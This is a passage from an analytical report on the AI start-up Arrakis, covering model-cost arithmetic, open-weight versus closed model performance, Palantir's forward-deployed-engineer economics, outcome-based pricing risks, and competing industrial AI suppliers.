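| 0.16 (average, Nagle and Yue) | 83% | Impossible: the most it can save is 68% |
| 0.52 (Kimi K3 against Opus 5) | Impossible: the most it can save is 48% | Impossible: the bill rises |

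A 70% saving is therefore realistic if a much cheaper model can do the work that accounts for about four-fifths of the spending. It is unachievable if the work needs a model as expensive as Kimi K3, unless the previous setup wasted tokens or used a more expensive model than Opus 5.

Wasted tokens are common, which makes *k* hard to guess. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness Dan and colleagues tested and 2.6 million in another, with almost the same success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found a fortyfold difference in token use between harnesses on 50 programming tasks, though some of that gap may come from how each harness counts tokens. Success rates differed by no more than eight points. A good harness could therefore save 70% with the same model, just by using 70% fewer tokens. If Arrakis's first version for a customer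 was built quickly and wasted tokens, fixing that would account for part of the saving.

The choice of model also changes *k*. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites research in which the model with the lower listed price turned out to cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons. Models that reason before they answer produce tokens that the customer pays for but may never see. A small, cheap model can become expensive by producing long, unproductive reasoning, which *OckBench* (2025) calls the "overthinking tax".

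The telecoms company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day, runs around 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*. If those percentages applied to spending, with *r* at 0.1 and no extra tokens, AT&T would save 36% now and 63% at its target. To reach Arrakis's figure, its customers would have to move a larger share of their work to cheaper models than AT&T hopes to move within a year. A small company with two or three routine tasks might manage that more easily than a large one with thousands.

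Customers can also save money while staying with the leading suppliers. On Lee's list, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.6 model cost 4% as much as its largest. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that business speakers at a conference credited cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as open models, with keeping their bills down. A fair test of Arrakis would compare its system with the cheapest suitable model from any supplier.

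Tokens may also be a small part of what the customer pays for, because Arrakis's engineers are expensive. If tokens are a tenth of the cost of a $500,000 project, cutting the token bill by 70% saves $35,000, or 7% of the total.

### How good are open-weight models now?

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models and handled just under 1% of the market. Closed models did only about 10% better than open ones on standard tests, and the best open models caught up within months. Closed models still handled 80% of the tokens, despite their higher prices. The researchers estimated that users could cut average prices by more than 70% by replacing closed models with open ones that were both cheaper and better on those tests.

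That is very close to Quintanilla's number, but Nagle and Yue compared prices per token, so their estimate leaves out any change in the number of tokens. They also warn that users may have good reasons to keep their current models, such as the cost of switching, trust in a supplier or dislike of foreign models.

Many developers have switched since. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an investor's blog post, puts open-weight models at 69.1% of tokens on OpenRouter. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that they reached 56% in August 2026 on a similar service run by the software company Vercel. But people who use these services are the most likely to shop around. Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open-weight models were still far from normal in large companies, and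 PwC's chief AI engineer told Kulp he didn't see them in use "at scale".

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists larger gaps in some skills, including about seven months for visual and spatial reasoning and six to seven for cybersecurity. The gap may be wider than public tests suggest, as *How far behind are open models* compared them with private tests and concluded that the public ones underestimate it by almost a factor of two.

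In Dan and colleagues' programming tasks, those months mattered most on the hardest problems. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the full set, failing four tasks, and Kimi K3 solved 97.5%, failing 16. On the 51 hardest tasks, Opus 5 solved 98.0%, Kimi K3 88.2% and GLM-5.3 84.3%. Purchasing is different from programming, but an open-weight model could probably handle its routine work too, and a customer would probably notice the change in the difficult cases.

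A few extra mistakes can cancel the saving from a cheaper model. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) calculated that, on difficult maths questions, slower and more expensive reasoning models were worth paying for once a mistake cost more than $0.20. Mistakes in purchasing cost far more than that. In Rana and Ivanov's ERP test, GPT-5.5 cost $5.28 per task, so cutting that by 70% would save about $3.70. If the cheaper model made one more mistake in every 100 tasks, and each extra mistake cost more than $370 to fix, the customer would be worse off.

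### Lock-in, private data and Chinese models

Customers have reasons besides price to want a choice of models. A Swiss executive told Quintanilla that everyone had first insisted on Microsoft's Copilot, then on OpenAI and then on Anthropic, and that he wanted somebody to "route me to the best provider". Being able to change models, which Arrakis promises, is valuable protection against a price rise, a withdrawn model or a change in terms. *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* (Falconer, 2026) argues that being unable to switch is a bigger risk than picking the wrong model. Falconer works for Confluent, a data software company, so he has some interest in customers mixing suppliers.

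Open-weight models also let a company keep its data on its own machines, which matters to a defence contractor or a manufacturer with secret designs. This only works if the company, or someone it trusts, runs the model, because sending requests to an outside host exposes the data to that host, whether the model is open or closed.

A rented server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so running a model in-house saves money over paying by the token only if the customer uses it heavily. If a suitable server costs $300 a day, the customer would have to process 60 million tokens a day to break even against Opus 5's price for tokens read, and about 690 million against a hosted copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A daily cash forecast is unlikely to need anywhere near that many, so most of Arrakis's customers would keep models in-house for privacy rather than to save money.

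Hosted open models are cheaper at first but can be awkward to use. A developer who built an agent product on several suppliers' models writes in *Open Models are ready for agents. Their APIs are not* that the services around open models often fall short. An agent depends on details such as how a model calls tools and whether the host stores repeated text so that the customer doesn't pay full price for it each time. Engineers have to work around any gaps and test the result.

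The models' country of origin may be the hardest limit. Quintanilla said that Arrakis uses Chinese models only "if the customer permits", and some aerospace and energy companies will surely refuse. Running a Chinese model on a company's own servers keeps the data out of China, but a security department or government client may still object. The alternatives he can offer include models from Mistral, a French company. In Epoch AI's data from May, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 11 points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The best open models trailed the best closed ones by eight points, so a ban on Chinese models could more than double that gap. Newer Western models may have narrowed it since.

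A customer who can change models may still find it hard to leave Arrakis, because after a year the harness contains the customer's rules, the connections to its old software and hundreds of corrections from its staff. De Rycker says the promise that customers keep their data also covers their intellectual property, but neither she nor Arrakis has said whether that includes the harness or the test cases. The test cases are especially worth asking for, because a customer who owns them can test any rival's system on its own work.

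## Can a company that sends engineers and charges for results make money?

An extra copy of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing, which is why successful software companies are so profitable. Arrakis has to send people along with each copy. Customers also owe about half of its usual fee only if Arrakis hits an agreed performance target, Quintanilla told Kahn. Both practices help Arrakis win cautious industrial customers but make it harder to earn money from them.

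Arrakis's accounts and contracts are private, so the best evidence on whether a company can make money by sending engineers to customers comes from Palantir, which has sold software this way for much longer and has to publish its accounts.

### What forward-deployed engineers do

A forward-deployed engineer works for the software supplier but spends much of the job inside the customer's organisation. Palantir invented the title, though accounts differ on when. Fourth Age's *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* dates it to two decades ago, soon after Palantir's founding in 2003. Hollands (2026), in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, dates it to 2011, when Palantir gave it to its solutions and integration engineers and nicknamed them "Deltas", after the US Army's Delta Force. Hollands argues that the new name raised the standing of people whom other firms treated as replaceable.

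Until 2016 Palantir had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). They alternate between the customer's team and the supplier's product team. Palantir expects them to spend about a quarter of their time on the customer's premises, and the healthcare company Commure expects up to half. One former Palantir engineer told Orosz about working on Airbus's final assembly line. Many start-ups also offer one of these engineers to win over customers who doubt that the product will work with their systems.

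The job differs from consulting because the engineer spends time with the product team. Suppose an engineer spends six weeks connecting an agent to one customer's ERP system. If somebody then turns everything specific to that customer into settings, the supplier can reuse most of the connection for the next customer that runs the same system. The second connection might take one week. Palantir says that manufacturers of medical equipment adapted features it had built to help oil companies optimise production, and that tools for handling data from oil wells later helped Formula One teams.

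Some of what Arrakis's engineers learn can't be reused for other customers. A rule that a particular buyer pays a week late is useless to a company that doesn't sell to that buyer, and it is confidential anyway. Arrakis has also promised not to train models for third parties on a customer's data. It can still reuse connections to common software, testing tools, permission controls and templates for jobs that most companies do similarly, such as matching invoices to orders. Arrakis will be able to reuse less of a deployment if more of it deals with one customer's habits and exceptions.

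### Does custom work ever get cheaper?

Critics of this model say it is consulting under another name. Simply Statistics' *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020), a blog post on the filing Palantir made before listing its shares, argued that custom consulting doesn't scale and is therefore worth less than boxed software. If each customer needs two engineers for a year, 100 customers need 200 engineers, so costs rise as fast as revenue.

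Defenders reply that the 100th customer needs far less work than the first, because most of the parts have already been built. Each side can be right about some companies, and a company's accounts should show which side is right about it.

Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2020, its annual report to the US securities regulator, sorts customers into three phases at the end of each year. Customers, including potential ones, who brought in less than $100,000 that year are in the "acquire" phase. Palantir typically runs short trials for them at little or no charge. Customers above $100,000 are in the "expand" phase if Palantir loses money on them and in the "scale" phase if it makes money.

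Contribution is the measure of profitability used here. Palantir defines it as revenue from a customer minus the costs of delivering and running the software and of sales and marketing. Those costs exclude employees' pay in shares. Contribution margin is contribution as a percentage of revenue.

| Phase at the end of 2019 | Revenue, 2019 | Contribution, 2019 | Revenue from the same customers, 2020 | Contribution, 2020 |
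|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | $0.6M | Loss of $65.4M | $77.1M | Profit of $13.2M (17%) |
| Expand | $176.3M | −43% | $360.4M | 47% |
| Scale | $565.7M | 55% | $613.4M | 70% |

In 2019 Palantir spent $66 million on customers who paid it $0.6 million. Those customers were profitable a year later, but Palantir had still lost about $52 million on them over the two years. A supplier that works this way has to fund its growth well before it sees any return.

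The 2019 margins for the expand and scale phases prove little, because Palantir sorted those customers by whether they made money. The 2020 margins are a fairer test because the groups were already fixed. Some of the recovery among expand customers would probably have happened anyway, since customers picked because they had a bad year tend to do better in the next one. The 15-point rise in the scale customers' margin is more persuasive, because Palantir had picked them for having a good year and chance alone should have pulled their margin down.

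The pandemic improved Palantir's 2020 results by cutting spending on travel and offices. Palantir also credited larger accounts, more efficient selling and centralised hosting, and reported that the time needed to install its software and start work with a customer had fallen more than fivefold in a year. The improvement continued in later years without the pandemic effect. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Palantir's annual report for 2025.

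| Palantir | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.74bn | $1.1bn | $2.9bn | $4.5bn |
| Gross margin | 67% | 68% | 80% | 82% |
| Contribution margin | 21% | 54% | 60% | 66% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$0.58bn | −$1.17bn | $0.31bn | $1.41bn |

Palantir spent 79 cents of each dollar of revenue on winning and serving customers in 2019, 46 cents in 2020 and 34 cents in 2025. From 2019 to 2025, its revenue grew sixfold, while that spending grew a little over two and a half times. Adding all of the company's share-based pay to the spending in both years barely changes the result. If custom work could grow only with headcount, spending should have risen as fast as revenue, so the defenders were right about Palantir in the end.

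Gross margin, the usual measure of a software business, would have hidden most of this. Palantir's gross margin in 2019 was 67%, similar to a software company's, but its contribution margin was only 21%. Palantir counts the staff who run pilots under sales and marketing, so much of the cost of sending engineers to new customers doesn't reduce its gross margin. If Arrakis reports a high gross margin, it would be worth checking where it records its engineers' salaries.

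Contribution margin is also incomplete, and Euromoney's *Palantir puts itself above Silicon Valley* mocked it for leaving out a company's other running expenses. In 2020 Palantir had a contribution margin of 54% but lost $1.17 billion, mainly because of $1.27 billion in share-based pay in the year it listed.

### Why Palantir's path may not carry over

Palantir took a very long time to make a profit. Fortune (2020) reported that in 2019, 16 years after its founding, Palantir made a net loss of about $580 million on revenue of $742 million. Its loss on acquire-phase customers in that year alone was 1.7 times all the money Arrakis has raised. Investors who had valued Palantir at $20 billion in 2015 could wait, but Arrakis would have to show progress much sooner or raise more money.

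Palantir's customers are also very large. They paid an average of $7.9 million each in 2020, and governments supplied 56% of revenue. Much of the company's recent growth has come from selling more to existing customers. On its third-quarter earnings call (Palantir, 2026), executives said the 20 largest customers brought in an average of $146 million each over 12 months, up 76% in a year. They also described a pilot of nearly $3 million with an industrial materials company that became a contract worth $29 million a year, and three others that grew roughly fivefold to fifteenfold. Palantir chose those examples for its investors, and the executives didn't mention any pilots that failed.

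A customer that starts with a cash forecast could expand in the same way, adding purchasing, then invoicing, then spare parts. Arrakis plans for this expansion, which matters more to profits than the first contract. But a mid-sized manufacturer has a limited number of such jobs, and will never spend what an army or an oil company can. The value of signed contracts can also grow much more slowly than revenue. Palantir's third-quarter revenue rose 96%, while the total value of its contracts rose 6% (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*).

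Forward deployed engineers have become harder to hire. Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that adverts for the role rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 in April 2026. Fortune (2026) found that the companies advertising in September 2026 included several that can easily outbid a start-up, such as Google and Microsoft. Arrakis has an advantage in its many former Palantir employees, who know the job and other people who do it, but they are also the people its rivals most want to hire.

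AI models can now write much of the code that connects one program to another, so a deployment should take fewer hours than Palantir's did in 2010. If so, Arrakis may reach margins like Palantir's sooner and with less money. But the same models also make it cheaper for a customer's own IT department to do the job and for rivals to match the price, so customers may end up keeping most of the saving.

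### How long could Arrakis's money last?

Staff are probably Arrakis's largest expense. The calculation below assumes that it has reached its target of 45 employees, that each costs $250,000 a year including taxes, travel and office space, and that it still has all $37.5 million and has no revenue. None of these assumptions comes from Arrakis.

| Assumed staff and cost per person | Yearly cost | Time until the money runs out |
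|---|---|---|
| 45 at $250,000 | $11.25M | 3.3 years |
| 45 at $350,000 | $15.75M | 2.4 years |
| 90 at $250,000 | $22.5M | 1.7 years |

The real period could be longer, because Arrakis has paying customers and will take time to hire 30 people, or shorter, because it has already spent some of the money and must also pay for AI models, computing and security. Either way, Arrakis has time to prove itself but not to lose money for 16 years, as Palantir did. Start-ups usually begin raising their next round well before the money runs out, so Arrakis may need good results to show investors within two years or so.

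Arrakis had three employees for every customer in July 2026. At that ratio, 45 employees would serve 15 customers, and each customer would have to pay $750,000 a year to cover the $11.25 million. If customers paid $500,000, Arrakis would need 23 of them. It would then have about two employees per customer, including those who sell, keep the accounts or work on the core product. If reuse is working, the number of employees per customer should fall as Arrakis grows, without a matching fall in what each customer pays.

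### How outcome-based pricing works

In an outcome-based contract, the customer pays part of the fee only if the supplier reaches an agreed result. Quintanilla's "about half" refers to the usual case, and he has not described a particular contract. He told Kahn that chief executives are tired of suppliers who won't commit to short timelines, which suggests that Arrakis's targets fall due within months.

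The two sides have to settle five things before the work starts. In an invented example, a manufacturer wants its depots to buy spare parts faster.

1. **Baseline.** They measure how long a purchase takes now, from an employee's request to the order. The average over the past year is ten days. If they used only the last month, which happened to be chaotic, they would get 14 days, and much of the later "improvement" would be a return to normal.
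2. **Target.** The contingent half of the fee falls due if the agent cuts the average by at least five days over three months.
3. **Measurement.** The ERP system records the times. The contract says which purchases count, and whether the clock stops while a manager is on holiday.
4. **Attribution.** They agree how to separate the agent's effect from everything else. Two depots get the agent first and two similar ones carry on as before.
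5. **Dispute.** They name somebody, perhaps an accountant, to decide if they disagree, and say what happens if the customer delays the data or its staff refuse to use the system.

Three months later, the average purchase takes four days in the depots with the agent, down from ten. But orders were slow that quarter, and the other two depots, which don't have the agent, also improved, from ten days to eight. The agent's own effect is therefore about four days. Half of Arrakis's fee depends on whether the contract counts the full six-day cut, which meets the target, or subtracts the two-day improvement in the other depots, which leaves Arrakis short of it.

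Many customers will skip the comparison because it delays the benefit in half the depots, and because there is nothing to compare a single headquarters with. The result is then easier to measure, but the customer learns less from it.

### What the supplier risks

Let the full fee be 1.0, with 0.5 payable in any event and 0.5 payable on success, and let the work cost Arrakis 0.7. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected profit is:

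> 0.5 + 0.5 × *p* − 0.7

Arrakis breaks even when *p* is 0.4, meaning it reaches 40% of its targets. A small change in the cost moves the break-even point a lot.

| Chance of success | Expected profit if the work costs 0.5 | If it costs 0.7 | If it costs 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

If costs overrun from 0.7 to 0.9 of the full fee, the success rate Arrakis needs to break even doubles. If costs are 0.5 or less, the fixed half of the fee covers them even if Arrakis misses every target. The reuse that made Palantir profitable would therefore help a company paid this way even more, because it would raise the profit on each contract and remove most of the risk.

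Luck matters a lot when there are only a few customers. Suppose Arrakis has five such contracts, each costing it 0.7 and each with a 60% chance of success. Its expected total profit is 0.5. It makes a loss if fewer than two succeed, and the chance of that is about 9% if the contracts are independent. They may not be, since all five customers use the same harness and a weakness in it could make them all miss their targets. In the worst case, where all five succeed or fail together, the chance of a loss is 40%.

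Arrakis also has to wait for the money. By the time somebody measures the result, it has spent 70% of the contract's value and received at most 50%. On 20 contracts of $500,000 each, that would tie up at least $2 million.

A contingent fee is a believable promise because a supplier that expects to hit only 30% of its targets would lose 0.05 on each of these contracts, so in theory it shouldn't offer them. This is some reason to take Arrakis's confidence seriously, but a start-up with $30 million of new money may accept losses to win its first well-known customers, as Palantir did with free pilots. The promise would also be weaker evidence of ability if the targets were easy. Arrakis has not said how many of its targets it has hit.

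### Does paying for results work?

Economists have studied payment for results for decades, mostly for employees. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable duties draw effort away from the others, so when the others matter enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

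In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Hong, Hossain, List and colleagues tested the idea on 126 workers in Chinese factories. Among workers on a flat wage, a bonus for quantity raised output a great deal but sharply lowered quality. Among those already on piece rates, the bonus raised output only a little, and quality stayed about the same.

Industrial maintenance is a more encouraging case. Under Rolls-Royce's "Power by the Hour" contracts, airlines pay for engine maintenance by the hour flown. Under the older arrangement, they pay for the labour and parts in each repair, so the repair company earns more when engines break down. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) compared the two kinds of contract using a large engine maker's records. It estimated that engines were 25% to 40% more reliable under performance-based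 contracts, after correcting for customers' choice of contract. More frequent scheduled maintenance and better care at each visit could both explain the gain.

Engines suit this kind of contract unusually well. The number of hours an engine has flown is easy to agree on. Its maker knows more about it than anyone else, spreads the risk over a large fleet and, like the airline, wants the engine to keep running. It is less obvious how to measure the success of an agent that handles purchasing, and Arrakis has only five customers to spread the risk over. The engine maker takes responsibility only for the part of the airline's business that it controls, and its pay doesn't depend on the airline's profits. Arrakis would be wise to write its targets in the same way.

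AI suppliers have so far charged for results mainly in customer service, where the tasks are small and numerous. In 2025 Intercom charged 99 cents for each query that its agent, Fin, resolved. A query counted as resolved if the customer confirmed it or left without asking for more help, so someone who gave up in frustration could count as a success. Salesforce began by charging $2 per conversation with its agents and in May 2025 added a price of 10 cents per action, both payable whether or not the agent solves the problem. These charges are simpler to bill and put the risk of failure back on the buyer.

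Suppliers of larger industrial systems tend to publish forecasts and figures for hours saved. On its November 2026 call, Palantir told investors that its software "will save" the builder McCarthy 30,000 hours a year in drafting contract language. That is the working time of about 15 people. Whether McCarthy benefits financially depends on what those people do instead. Under a contract that charges for hours saved, a customer would have to pay before anyone knew whether the saved time had made or saved it money.

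### Hitting the target without helping the customer

In the purchasing example, the customer can lose money even with careful measurement. Suppose the manufacturer makes 5,000 purchases a year, worth $50 million in all, and the agent saves two hours of staff time on each. At $40 an hour, that saves $400,000. The agent is fast partly because it takes the first acceptable quote and no longer waits for a third supplier to reply. If that raises prices by an average of 1%, the manufacturer pays an extra $500,000 for its parts. Arrakis still earns its full fee because the agent hit its target, but the customer is $100,000 worse off even before paying that fee.

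Nobody in this story has cheated, since the contract rewarded speed and someone else was responsible for price. The one purchasing result that Arrakis has publicised, a 90% cut in the time a purchase takes, also measures speed. The company has not said what happened to prices or errors.

A customer can protect itself by adding a second condition, for example that average prices don't rise faster than the market. It can also hold back some of the contingent fee for six months to see whether the gain lasts after Arrakis's engineers leave. Each extra condition makes the contract harder to agree and easier to dispute, and lowers Arrakis's chance of being paid. After three or four extra conditions, Arrakis might reasonably ask for a higher fee.

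The targets also affect Arrakis's own engineers. When half the fee depends on the next eight weeks, an engineer will be tempted to write whatever works for this customer and put off making it reusable. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem inside the supplier, because hitting the target is easier to measure than building the product. If engineers put off that work too often, the contracts that win customers will also keep each new deployment as expensive as the last. Sending engineers back to the product team on a fixed schedule, whatever the state of the current project, would help.

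### Why family-controlled firms buy first

Quintanilla told Kahn it was "an open secret" that Arrakis had made the most progress with family-controlled firms. He said their owners "think long term" and can push a project through from the top, and that he can build relationships with them that aren't just transactions.

The explanation makes sense for a company that sells this way. An owner who runs the business can approve an unusual contract in one meeting, while a large listed company might send it through purchasing, legal and IT departments that have never seen a fee like it. The owner can also order plant managers to make time for the engineers, who can't reach the target without their help. Neither side can foresee everything that might affect the measured result, so some trust makes it much easier to accept that half the fee depends on it.

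The evidence is thin, though, because Arrakis had five customers at the time, and its best group of buyers may have been two or three companies. Families control many listed companies, especially in shipping, so the press release's emphasis on customers listed in New York doesn't contradict Quintanilla. He was also explaining how he sells to conservative European industrial firms, and buyers in the United States may behave differently. The Middle East, where Arrakis plans an office, has many large family-owned groups and could suit it better.

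Europe has many family-controlled manufacturers, and they are a sensible place for an unknown company to start. But an owner who can sign a contract in one meeting can also cancel it that quickly. Many of these manufacturers are also mid-sized, so they are unlikely to become accounts worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Palantir relied on accounts of that size to earn back what it spent on pilots.

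The relationships with owners also seem to be Quintanilla's own. One chief executive can know 15 owners well, and perhaps 30, but 30 customers at $500,000 each would bring in at most $15 million a year. To grow much beyond that, Arrakis will have to find salespeople the families trust as much as him, or learn to sell to companies where no single person can approve a deal.

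## Who else is selling AI to industrial companies?

A manufacturer that wants AI in its operations can choose among suppliers far larger than Arrakis. Prometheus and PhysicsX help engineers design products, and Palantir sells a platform for a company's data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have begun sending their own engineers to customers, as Arrakis does. Consultancies such as Accenture have sold advice and labour to the same executives for decades. Quintanilla told Kahn how Arrakis differs from Prometheus, Palantir and the consultancies, but Kahn doesn't quote him on how it differs from the model makers, which are probably its closest rivals.

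### Designing the aircraft, or running everything around it

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, runs Prometheus with Vik Bajaj, a former Google executive. They want to build an "artificial general engineer", a set of tools that would help engineers design complicated products and work out how to make them. Bezos says in Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) that getting 10% more thrust from an existing jet engine can take ten years, and that he wants to make such projects at least ten times faster.

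In November Bezos said that the tools had designed analogue chips and radios in 12 hours (Tiarsmith, *Such A Funny Idea*, 2026), though for now the claim rests on his word. A Chinese account of the event, 宇航猿's *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (2026), estimates that the same work would take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, is trying the tools on two projects.

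PhysicsX, a London company, focuses on simulation. To test a turbine blade on a computer, engineers usually divide the air around it into millions of cells and calculate the flow through each one. PhysicsX (2026) says its AI models predict physical behaviour in seconds instead of hours or days. An engineer could then try thousands of shapes and run the slow calculation only on the best few.

Quintanilla told Kahn that if Prometheus worked with Airbus, it would build AI for "the core engineering of building an aircraft", while Arrakis would "take care of everything around it". If Airbus wanted a lighter hinge for a cargo door, for example, tools like those Prometheus is building might propose the shape and the machining steps. Somebody would then have to find a titanium supplier, compare quotes, fit the deliveries to the assembly schedule and keep enough old hinges for aircraft already in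 service. Arrakis wants to do that work, little of which needs a model of physics.

The boundary is less clear in practice. If titanium has a 40-week wait, a heavier steel hinge may be the better choice, so a good design tool would need the purchasing department's information. Bajaj told CNBC that it is now possible to treat the whole path from design to manufacturing as one AI problem. Prometheus has also bought General Agents, whose agent operates ordinary software, according to the investment research site Sacra. PhysicsX says its software already extends to manufacturing and equipment in operation.

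Still, neither company appears to sell cash forecasts or supplier comparisons. Axios reports that Prometheus isn't about automating factories, and in June its founders would not say when it would release its first product. The design companies may even increase demand for Arrakis's agents. If engineers could design a valve in a day, waiting for quotes, castings and approvals would make up most of the delay, and manufacturers would have more reason to speed up purchasing.

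Prometheus could become a more direct threat by buying Arrakis's potential customers. According to Axios, its founders have reportedly sought $100 billion for a sister company that would buy old industrial businesses and pass their data to Prometheus. Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, writes that the plan also includes building competitors from scratch. Bezos and Bajaj wouldn't discuss it with either publication. If the plan goes ahead, Arrakis will probably struggle to sell to the acquired companies. But other manufacturers may hesitate to share data with Prometheus when its sister company could buy their nearest competitor, and Arrakis has no such plans.

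### Is Palantir's technology becoming "legacy"?

Palantir competes with Arrakis for the operational work. Its software connects a customer's separate systems and organises their records into a map of things staff recognise, such as aircraft, parts and orders. In 2023 Palantir launched its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets language models use that map to answer questions and carry out permitted actions. An agent that spots a late shipment and drafts a replacement order could run on either company's software. Palantir's engineers have already worked on Airbus's final assembly line, so Airbus may already have a supplier for part of "everything around" the aircraft.

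Quintanilla called Palantir "a fantastic company", but one with "a very hefty price point" and technology "starting to become legacy". In software, legacy means old and hard to change but still in use. He argues that Arrakis could design its product around AI agents from the start, while Palantir had to add them to a platform it had built for other purposes. The former Palantir employees on his team may well know Palantir's weak points, but they also have an interest in pointing them out.

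Palantir's customers don't seem put off. Its revenue rose 93% in the second quarter of 2026 and its sales to US companies rose 149%, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Revenue growth reached 96% in the third quarter. This doesn't refute Quintanilla, because a product can sell well for years after engineers start to call it outdated, as many ERP systems have. But a start-up that hopes to replace Palantir needs buyers who are unhappy with it, and these figures show little sign of them.

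He has a stronger case on price. Palantir closed 220 deals worth at least $1 million in the second quarter, including 73 worth at least $10 million. A manufacturer with $500,000 a year to spend would be a small customer for Palantir but a good one for Arrakis. The two may not compete often yet, because Palantir is growing fastest in the United States, where Arrakis had only just signed its first customer in July. They will compete more if Arrakis grows in New York, or if AI makes Palantir's software cheap enough to install at smaller companies.

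### Model makers with their own engineers

OpenAI set up the OpenAI Deployment Company in May 2026 with more than $4 billion of initial investment, and kept majority ownership. According to OpenAI (2026), a typical project begins with a study of where AI could help most. The customer's managers then help choose a few workflows, and engineers build and test the new systems inside the organisation. Arrakis works in a very similar way, apart from the choice of models.

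The Deployment Company is adding engineers by acquiring other firms. At its launch it agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 suitable staff and clients such as Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. It later agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, for an undisclosed sum. That deal would give it hundreds of forward-deployed engineers in total, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*.

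Anthropic chose private equity firms as its main partners. These firms buy whole companies, try to make them more profitable and usually sell them some years later. In May 2026, Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs announced a new services company with about $1.5 billion in committed capital, Fortune (2026) reported. Hellman & Friedman (2026) introduced it as Ode with Anthropic on 15 July, a week before Arrakis came out of stealth. Ode's core team combines the staff of Fractional AI, an AI services firm that was part of the deal, with engineers from Anthropic.

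Ode looks like the most direct competitor. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) lists mid-sized manufacturers among the intended customers because they lack the staff to build AI systems themselves. In its example, engineers meet with doctors and IT staff and build tools that fit how the doctors already work. The project Quintanilla described to Kahn takes the same approach with a shipping company's finance team.

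Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, followed on 30 June with a $1 billion unit. It plans to start with "thousands" of engineers, working in groups of five or six inside one customer at a time, according to *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers* (Constantin, 2026). If "thousands" means 2,000, that makes more than 300 groups, compared with the two or three that Arrakis's entire staff could have formed in July.

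The model makers need these engineers partly because their models are becoming harder to tell apart, as Axios points out in its report on Northslope. Help with installation gives customers another reason to choose a supplier and leads them to use more of its models. An engineer at Ode is unlikely to recommend that a customer move most of its work from Claude to a cheaper Chinese model, although that might be the best advice.

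A model maker could also charge less for its engineers' time and earn the money back on tokens. On small projects, though, this would fund only a small discount. If tokens are a tenth of the price of a $500,000 project, and half of what the customer pays for them is profit, the model maker earns $25,000 from them, enough to cut the project's price by 5%. To offer a bigger discount, it would have to spend investors' money or bet that the customer will use many more tokens later. The OpenAI Deployment Company has $4 billion available, so it can afford many such bets.

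### Why a packaged product matters

Anthropic also sells manufacturers Claude for Manufacturing, an add-on to its AI assistant that needs no visiting engineers. It launched on 12 November 2026. *Anthropic launches ‘Claude for Manufacturing’* (Kinney, 2026) reports that the add-on has 17 "skills", or sets of instructions for particular tasks, including quoting for a new job, finding another supplier, investigating a failed inspection and diagnosing a breakdown. Four connectors link Claude to Autodesk Fusion (a design program), Infor and Oracle NetSuite (business software), and Microsoft 365.

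Arrakis builds agents for work like preparing quotes and sending requests to suppliers. A packaged product can hurt the maker of a custom one without matching it, as long as it is good enough to lower what the customer will pay for the rest of the work. In an invented example, a manufacturer spends $200,000 a year preparing quotes.

| Invented figures, per year | Saving on staff time | Cost | Net gain |
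|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged product | $80,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Custom agent at $50,000 | $120,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Custom agent at $100,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |

Before the packaged product came out, the manufacturer would have gained from any custom agent that cost less than $120,000 a year. Now it should pay no more than $50,000 a year, even though the custom agent still does the job better, because buying the package instead would bring a net gain of $70,000 a year.

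The effect will vary a lot between customers. The package may cover most of what a small factory running NetSuite and Microsoft 365 needs. But the four connectors don't include SAP, whose ERP software many of the largest manufacturers use, or the decades-old programs that Arrakis says its customers depend on. Somebody also has to specify which of a manufacturer's customers pay late and which spreadsheet tab is out of date. The manufacturer could do this itself, but it may be glad to pay an engineer who has done it elsewhere.

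Arrakis can also use such products. It often starts projects with Anthropic's models, and a ready-made connector to a common ERP system could save its engineers weeks. But its competitors and customers can use the same connector, so the saving is likely to lower prices. Prices should stay up for longer on work that depends on old software, unusual rules or several systems at once.

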